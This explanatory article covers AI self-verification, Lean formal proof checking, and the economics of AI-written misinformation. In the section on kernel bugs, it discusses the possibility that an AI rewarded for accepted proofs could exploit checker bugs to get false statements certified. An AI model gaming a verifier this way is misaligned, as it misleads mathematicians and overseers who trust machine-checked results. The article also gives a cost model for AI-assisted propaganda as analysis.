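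Language models still had difficulty with more advanced mathematics in mid-2026. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), leading models missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and the models that were better at writing proofs were not consistently better at checking them. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard model check found the errors in eight of ten invalid proofs. All of these proofs were written in ordinary language, whereas a program can check a proof written in a formal language.

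### Where the gap disappears or reverses

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between checking and answering as the gain in accuracy when a model filters its own answers. They found almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. Their explanation is that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, so checking adds little.

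Davidson and colleagues reply that the models may have seen these facts often enough to close the gap. That is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 41 percent, unless the questions divide into facts the model knows well and facts it doesn't know at all. The difference between the tests may matter more. Davidson and colleagues had commercial models judge false statements made by altering true ones, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given. A model can easily reject an arbitrary wrong score but still accept a wrong score it would have given as its own answer.

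Song and colleagues also tested four-by-four sudokus, which should be much easier to check than to solve. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent but did essentially nothing for the smaller ones, since even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models can generate better than they understand. This paper is separate from the 2026 study of synthetic media with the same main title. West's team compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue and summarization. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing acceptable responses but did worse than people at picking the correct response from a list. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a text 100 percent of the time when the wrong options were off topic, but 19 percent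 of the time when they were subtly wrong.

A model can write better than people and choose worse than people while still choosing better than it writes, so this is not quite the reverse of the gap. Many of the tasks also had a wide range of acceptable answers, which favors writing over choosing. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) more directly compared a random answer from a model with the one the same model picked as its best, and reported that models struggle to tell their own answers apart.

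Newer models can check far harder material than GPT-4 could, as the olympiad results show, but solving and checking still develop separately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not make it better at checking its own solutions, although training it only to check did make it better at solving.

### Choosing among many answers

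Developers can use the gap to get better answers from an existing model. They sample many answers to a question and keep the one a verifier rates highest. In one version, the model generates answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

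Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. It accepts 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67 percent of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 27 points. If the verifier also accepted 90 percent of the wrong answers, it would accept 36 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, so 40 percent of the accepted answers would be correct and the gain would be zero.

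The gain therefore disappears when the verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones. This happens when the verifier shares the generator's mistakes, because the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. When correct answers are rare, most of the answers a verifier accepts can be wrong, as happened to the toxicologist who received mostly fake reports. An answer accepted only after many attempts deserves less trust, because the questions that need many attempts are mostly hard.

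Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a more thorough set to see which were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the second set more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. When the researchers penalized accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some models zero.

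Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier of a different family. Models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more alike. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. Some newer models had less to gain from a separate check because they already checked while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

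A verifier may accept many of its own wrong answers because it is lenient toward all wrong answers, not because it favors its own. To test for favoritism, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. After adjusting for each verifier's general leniency, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still higher when the verifier had written it.

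Taking the model's most common answer, or majority vote, sometimes works better than having a verifier select one. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared the two methods on questions about videos. On one benchmark, selection by a verifier beat the majority vote by 9.4 points. On another, where the vote was already right 91 percent of the time, selection lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

A model that finds an error may also fail to fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. When an agent's check reported an error, the report was right 93 percent of the time on average, but the agents left many errors unreported. They repaired only 49 percent of the errors they had correctly found.

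### Training on the chosen answers

A developer can also train the model on the answers its verifier accepted, so that it produces similar answers on the first attempt. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each training question, checked them itself and learned from those that passed. Its score on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by 10 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is about three more correct answers.

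The gains shrink quickly when a model repeats the process. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds on grade-school mathematics problems, at a similar rate in small and large models. The process adds no new information, so the model can learn only what its own checks can already detect. Its answers also became less varied. After training, the model was more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to produce one within many, perhaps because its checks had discarded rare correct answers. If the checks consistently favor a certain kind of mistake, training reinforces that mistake too, a problem covered in a later section.

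Other models can supply new information. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different families answer each question in turn, and the last model saw the earlier answers. Each model then trained on its own answer, adjusting more if that answer had done little to predict the final one. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks, and the gap between checking and answering shrank by 26 to 40 percent. Here too, the improvement leveled off over repeated rounds.

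## Formal proof, where checking is cheapest

People and language models usually check a proof by reading it and judging whether each step is convincing, and both sometimes approve steps that are wrong. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs mechanically. The author writes the proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning, and the program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematicians who use proof assistants mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

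### How Lean checks a proof

This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Line 1 names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, *a* and *b*. Line 2 states the assumptions that *a* is twice some number *k* and *b* is twice some number *m*. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) Line 3 states the conclusion that *a* + *b* is twice some number *n*, and the word `by` begins the proof. Lines 4 and 5 take the *k* and *m* from the assumptions and give them names. Line 6 supplies *k* + *m* as the required *n* and runs `omega`, a tool for simple arithmetic, to confirm that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). If line 6 supplied *k* alone, Lean would report an error.

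Tools like `omega` are complicated and may contain mistakes, but users don't have to trust them. Each tool must produce a fully detailed proof, which Lean's *kernel*, a much smaller program, checks against the rules of logic.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or how persuasive it is. An adversary who submits 10,000 plausible but invalid proofs therefore gains nothing unless the kernel has a bug.

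Proofs can also cite theorems that others have already formalized. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### What a check costs

Until recently, writing the formal proof was the hard part. Mathematicians proved the four color theorem in 1976, but nobody formally verified it until 2005, according to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. That proof was 13 million lines long, compared with about 500,000 for Kepler.

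Checking is much faster. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that a new checker, con-leche, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

AI systems can now find new theorems and formally prove them. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data can't need exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its AI system completed a proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because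 experts had gone through it and understood it.

Later that month, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and The Record reported in December that the proofs were machine-checked in Lean. One paper describes a new attack. Lean could confirm the mathematics, but cryptographers still had to work out whether the attack breaks the encryption standards in use, and they concluded that it doesn't.

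### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. At a minute per line, a full-time referee would need about 140 years to read it once.

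Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), four questions to ask about any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers answered them within a day.

Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. This was easy to answer here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

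The next question is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical files containing the fully detailed proof.

The volunteers also had to check that the code did not prove some other statement with the same name. They wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in that file.

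Finally, they ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on the proof, and all of them accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that ordinary Lean proofs may use. This matters because the kernel would also accept a proof that adds its conclusion as a new axiom.

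In Sutherland's tests, con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and an older checker called nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. If a thread costs 5 cents an hour, the runs cost about 17 cents and $1.85. These estimates leave out compiling the code and the volunteers' time, but both are small compared with months of expert work.

A formal check can still take a lot of computation if the proof consists mainly of calculation. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Earlier in November, a project had used Lean to confirm this only for the zeros up to a height of 100 million. Compiling and checking that result took more than 240,000 processor hours, according to project figures posted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, which would cost more than $12,000 at 5 cents an hour. Alpöge's proof covers all the zeros and takes far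 less computation to check, because it replaces the case-by-case calculation with a general argument.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs that make it accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a kernel bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) says the developers pushed a fix one hour after someone reported the bug.

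Nanoda had accepted the same false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that independent checkers add little protection. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compares using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

De Moura answers that the two programs had unrelated bugs, and that the developers of nanoda had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. The disproof got past nanoda only because the copy was outdated. This supports using several checkers, but they have to be up to date and have independent errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

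Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. He also thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is reassuring about the agents people have used, but a company that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting a bug to get a proof accepted.

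### When the formal statement is wrong

Even a bug-free kernel could not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

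People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author wrote "for some numbers" instead of "for all numbers", the statement would be trivially true (1³ + 1³ is not 1³), and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

Mismatches between formal and informal statements are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov et al., 2025) reported that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems in miniF2F, a widely used test of AI theorem provers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had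 not said otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked its main result.

An expert can usually compare a short formal statement with the original in a few minutes, but it takes much longer if Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. AI wrote the definitions behind the statement, which run to about 5,600 lines and would take 93 hours to read at a minute per line. When Buzzard wrote his post on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

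Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false. If the definitions had accidentally left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it makes the theorem easy.

A correct formal statement also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone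 who took the Lean code as a check of the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, because Lean has checked only the weaker version.

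They also argue that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts is harder than the halting problem. But their result covers arbitrary texts, and an author can avoid much of the difficulty by writing the important statements in Lean from the start.

### Verified software

Programmers can use proof assistants to show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise description of the behavior they want. In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura said that Lean can verify whatever someone cares about in a program, if they can express it in mathematics.

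Lean's website has an example about binary search, a fast way to look up a value in a sorted list. The theorem guarantees that if the program reports a value as missing, the value is missing from the part of the list the program searched. This rules out a common kind of bug in which the search skips an entry. But a program that always returned the first position would also satisfy this theorem, because it would never report anything missing. A full specification also needs a theorem that any position the program returns contains the right value. Neither theorem covers how long the search takes.

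Proving software correct used to take far more work than writing it. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core of the system, unrelated to Lean's kernel). Its developers reported in 2009 that they had spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing it and about 20 person-years on the proof, nine of them on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of 8,700 lines of C. It assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, so a fault in either could still have made the system misbehave.

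AI has started to reduce this effort. In 2025, the best language model tested on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, completed fewer than 5 percent of the correctness proofs on its first attempt. By October 2026, Lean shipped with con-leche, a proof checker that Claude had written and proved correct under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had begun on July 30, so the project took less than three months, including work on an earlier design that he abandoned because it was too slow. A separate project to verify a Lean checker without relying on AI had been running for years.

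Con-leche is specified never to accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that standard set theory contains no contradiction. The proof that it meets this specification rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, including the kind behind the Collatz disproof. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof through. However, the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so con-leche is not fully independent of that kernel.

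Con-leche is an unusually favorable case because one sentence captures almost everything its users want from it, which isn't true of most software. A hospital could prove that its appointment system never books two patients into the same slot, but it would struggle to define mathematically what makes a schedule fair or convenient. If AI writes the specification as well as the program, someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it leaves out anything important.

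### Proof and understanding

Some mathematicians object that a correct proof is only part of what they want. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration on behalf of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Famous problems were useful targets because solving them usually required new ideas, which mathematicians then explained and simplified until students could learn them. The signatories fear that companies racing to settle such problems will produce answers without the ideas.

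One of OpenAI's October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, illustrates the concern. The conjecture is about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the proof's release that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help.

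In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. For instance, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups already filled thousands of pages and was more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs as they have interpreted difficult human ones.

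Formal proofs can also help people understand an argument. De Moura describes how a team led by Johan Commelin verified a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about his own proof. The team simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle" of the argument.

Some proofs take longer to understand than others. Within days of PSI's announcement, four theorists had written an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof for other experts. They were unusually well prepared, because they had proved a special case in August and had seen the proof before the public did. The Riemann proof has been harder to explain. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide drafted with AI help within two days of the proof's release. It reduces the hypothesis to 13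 other statements, none of which it proves outright. A computer can check the proof in a few minutes, but Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

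## What false content costs to produce

Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines in a few minutes, but no program can determine as conclusively whether a news story or social media post is true. Cheap generation therefore doesn't help someone submitting invalid proofs to Lean, but it can help people who spread falsehoods. How much they gain depends on what they were paying before and whether writing was ever their main expense.

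### A cost model from 2023

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much language models could save influence operations, which are organized covert attempts to sway opinion. The estimate covers only the cost of writing short social media posts.

If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*. Musser took both figures from press reports about Russian operations. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. One employer expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, while an older operation expected five or six tweets. Across these ranges, a post costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and the expected cost is 44 cents.

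With a language model, the person no longer writes the posts. The model drafts them, and the person approves or rejects each draft, perhaps after a light edit. Let *α* be how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *c* the cost of running the model for one draft. Reviewing a draft costs *w*/(*αL*), and the operation needs 1/*p* drafts on average for each usable post. The model saves money when

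(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Because *c* is small, this is roughly the same as *α* > 1/*p*. If one draft in four is usable, the reviewer has to check more than four drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

Suppose a human-written post costs 44 cents, *α* is 6 and the model costs 1 cent per draft. Reviewing a draft then costs 44/6, or about 7.3 cents, for a total of 8.3 cents per draft. If half the drafts are usable, a post costs about 17 cents. If a quarter are usable, it costs about 33 cents, which is still cheaper than paying someone to write it. The saving disappears when fewer than about 19 percent are usable.

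Nobody had measured *α* for propaganda, so Musser tried values from 2 to 10, which roughly matches studies of programmers who use AI. Averaged over all the uncertain inputs, using a language model saved money once about 25 percent of its drafts were usable, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51 percent. Most of that uncertainty came from *α*.

If 75 percent of drafts were usable, an operation would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some states post on this scale. Musser estimated from data released by Twitter that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had posted at least 15 million tweets for each country by the end of 2021. Some of those campaigns were already automated and would have saved little, and even for the others, $3 million is a small sum for a government.

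### The propagandist is also a verifier

In the example where half the drafts are usable, about 15 of the 17 cents go to human review and 2 cents go to running the model. The propagandist therefore spends almost 90 percent of the writing budget on verification. The reviewer counts a post as usable if it serves the campaign and does not look out of place, whether or not it is true.

Cheaper checking can therefore help the attacker too. If software could review drafts for 1 cent each, the 17-cent post would cost 4 cents. Making the drafts free would save only 2 cents. Propagandists can use software that judges whether a text sounds natural, but software that judges whether a claim is true mostly helps readers.

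Propagandists can also accept a high error rate. Musser notes that when a campaign aims only to distract people, the quality of individual posts hardly matters and full automation may work. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that nobody had read the drafts. These errors can expose a campaign, but they do far less damage than a similar mistake would do to a newspaper.

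AI companies can raise a propagandist's costs by monitoring how people use their models and closing suspicious accounts. In Musser's cost model, good enough monitoring could cancel the entire saving from using AI if the only alternative were hiring writers. Monitoring raises costs much less when propagandists can download another model and run it unmonitored. If that model performed 90 percent as well, and both produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

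### Prices and reliability since 2023

When Musser wrote in 2023, OpenAI charged about 0.24 cents for GPT-4 to write a 40-token post (a token is a word or part of one). In Huang and colleagues' 2026 test of fake news articles, the cheapest model wrote a whole article for 0.13 cents. This fall in price barely affects the result of Musser's 2023 cost model, because the reviewer's wages make up most of the cost.

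The model's reliability affects the cost more. If every draft were usable, the post in the example would cost 8 cents. If the operator trusted the model enough to stop reviewing its drafts, the post would cost 1 cent, and 10 million posts would cost $100,000 instead of the $4.4 million that human writers would charge. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still need a reviewer, because their success depends on consistency and quality.

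Outsiders can't put a current figure on *p* because operators don't publish how many drafts they reject. But the threshold of one usable draft in four was always low. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the intended point. Making the intended point is a lenient test, but current models are far more capable than GPT-3. For short posts, the remaining question is how many campaigns no longer need a reviewer.

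Once writing costs almost nothing, an operation's other expenses limit what it can do. Musser observes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing made up a third of an operation's budget, making it free would cut the total by at most a third.

### Attention as the scarce input

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because supply never limited its spread. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them. Its members have no special access to such stories, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. More supply would matter only if many people wanted false stories and could not find any. A false story also has no effect until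 somebody sees it, and AI does not give people more time to read.

Simon, Altay and Mercier apply similar reasoning to quality. They argue that most people would never see the improved fakes because they get their news from a handful of established outlets, and that AI can also help those outlets produce better journalism. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall, because people read so much more reliable news.

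The argument is strong against the idea that twice as many false articles would do twice as much harm, but it has two limits, which follow from what Simon and colleagues report. First, their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Second, they credit journalists, fact-checkers and other experts with keeping misinformation rare there. The low exposure they describe is therefore partly a result of verification work, and it may not last if AI adds to that work faster than it helps the people who do it.

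### What the 2024 elections showed

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not occur, and that traditional sources of influence, such as politicians' willingness to mislead, mattered much more.

They explain this mainly by how hard it is to persuade voters of anything. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites Kalla and Broockman, who pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the effect of advertising and personal contact on whom people vote for in general elections was zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect, which suggests that the cost of writing one more hardly matters.

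Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the warnings before the 2024 American election rested on very little evidence, but argues that researchers still know little about AI's effect on elections. Small effects are hard to detect but can decide a close election.

The advertising experiments also leave out fake grassroots support. Voters usually know that an advertisement comes from a campaign and can discount it, but *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* warns that groups of AI-controlled accounts could make a view seem to have the support of ordinary people. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus explains that this might work because people decide what is normal partly by looking at their peers. Enough fake peers could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's.

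In reply to the worry that people come to believe what they hear often, Simon and Altay cite experiments in which repetition did not increase belief if people distrusted the source. This makes it harder to dismiss the concern about false content from someone who seems to be a neighbor, because people may trust that person more than a campaign. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, because it was entirely speculative at the time.

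It has since become less speculative. Marcus cites documents, released by the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, about an AI-driven system called GoLaxy, which combines data harvesting, profiling and invented personas for large operations. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that governments and other groups are using AI to mass-produce content and spread it through automated accounts. This is good evidence that operators think AI is worth paying for, but weak evidence that they are changing minds, because propagandists too find it hard to measure their success.

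Chatbots give false content a way around the shortage of attention. The Soufan Center reports that language models occasionally link to websites and posts that belong to foreign information operations. *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information. A website with almost no readers of its own could therefore reach people through a chatbot's answers. This complicates the argument that unread content does no harm, although "occasionally" could mean anything from a nuisance to a serious problem.

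### How readers respond to AI-written falsehoods

Persuading someone to change a vote is harder than misleading them about a particular fact. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested the easier task in two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning regardless of whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

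The experiments also compared remedies. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their trust in such information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's claims did reduce it, and combining the two eliminated it. Effective defense therefore takes more work than issuing a warning, because one general warning can cover any number of false articles, but somebody has to research a debunking for each false claim.

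Readers can't reliably protect themselves by spotting machine-written text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, asked 504 people to judge short news texts. Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time about whether a person or a machine had written a text, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They did better at telling false news from real news, with 68.1 percent accuracy on fake content. People who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

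Taking longer seemed to help. Participants who answered within 34 seconds judged the truth of a text correctly 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.1 percent for slower answers. But the gain is too small to justify the time for someone scrolling through hundreds of posts, because an extra half minute on each of 200 posts would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2 percent over the first ten texts to 60.9 percent over texts 21 to 30. If this is fatigue, a large volume of false content could do harm by tiring readers. But the evidence is thin, because participants gave fewer than five judgments each on average (2,438 in total). The later figure therefore comes from the small minority who kept going, who may have differed from the rest from the start. The texts also came from older models, the newest of which was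 GPT-4o.

### What fact-checkers find

*What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity Full Fact checks. That share doesn't measure how common they are online, because fact-checkers choose what to check. The number of checks also can't grow with the supply of falsehoods. Full Fact produced a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), and a small staff could not have doubled that even if AI had doubled the number of fakes.

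Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assesses the possible effects of 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots. People across the UK had seen these examples tens of millions of times in total.

The researchers judged 94 of the examples to be substantially misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They also asked whether each one could have specific consequences, such as violence, financial loss from a scam or harm to someone's health. They found substantive potential for this in 46 examples, and little or none in 66. At least 48 examples were therefore substantially misleading but unlikely to have such consequences.

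The study offers some support to both sides of the dispute. Most of the fakes probably did little damage, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. But 41 percent is a large share to have the potential for serious harm, and some of the possible outcomes, such as social unrest, could affect a whole society. The study rates potential harm, not harm that occurred. Its examples are a snapshot rather than a representative sample, so the 41 percent cannot be applied to AI-generated falsehoods in general.

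Nobody can tell which fakes matter without looking at them, so even a fake that fools no one can take up time that a fact-checker needed for a dangerous one.

### When both sides scale up

Defenders can use AI as well, so attack and defense can both grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the effect of such growth on invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They kept the ratio of the two sides' investments fixed and asked whether the attacker does better or worse as both investments increase.

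In their cyberattack model, a system has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds eight, the average falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Equal growth in the number of flaws each side finds helps the attacker at first, while the defender still misses many, and later helps the defender, as fewer flaws remain to be missed.

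This pattern depends in particular on a fully covered point being safe and on the defender eventually being able to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they could block every path to a ship. If each missile faces one interceptor that works half the time, five out of ten missiles get past, and 50 out of 100, so equal growth in missiles and interceptors always favors the attacker.

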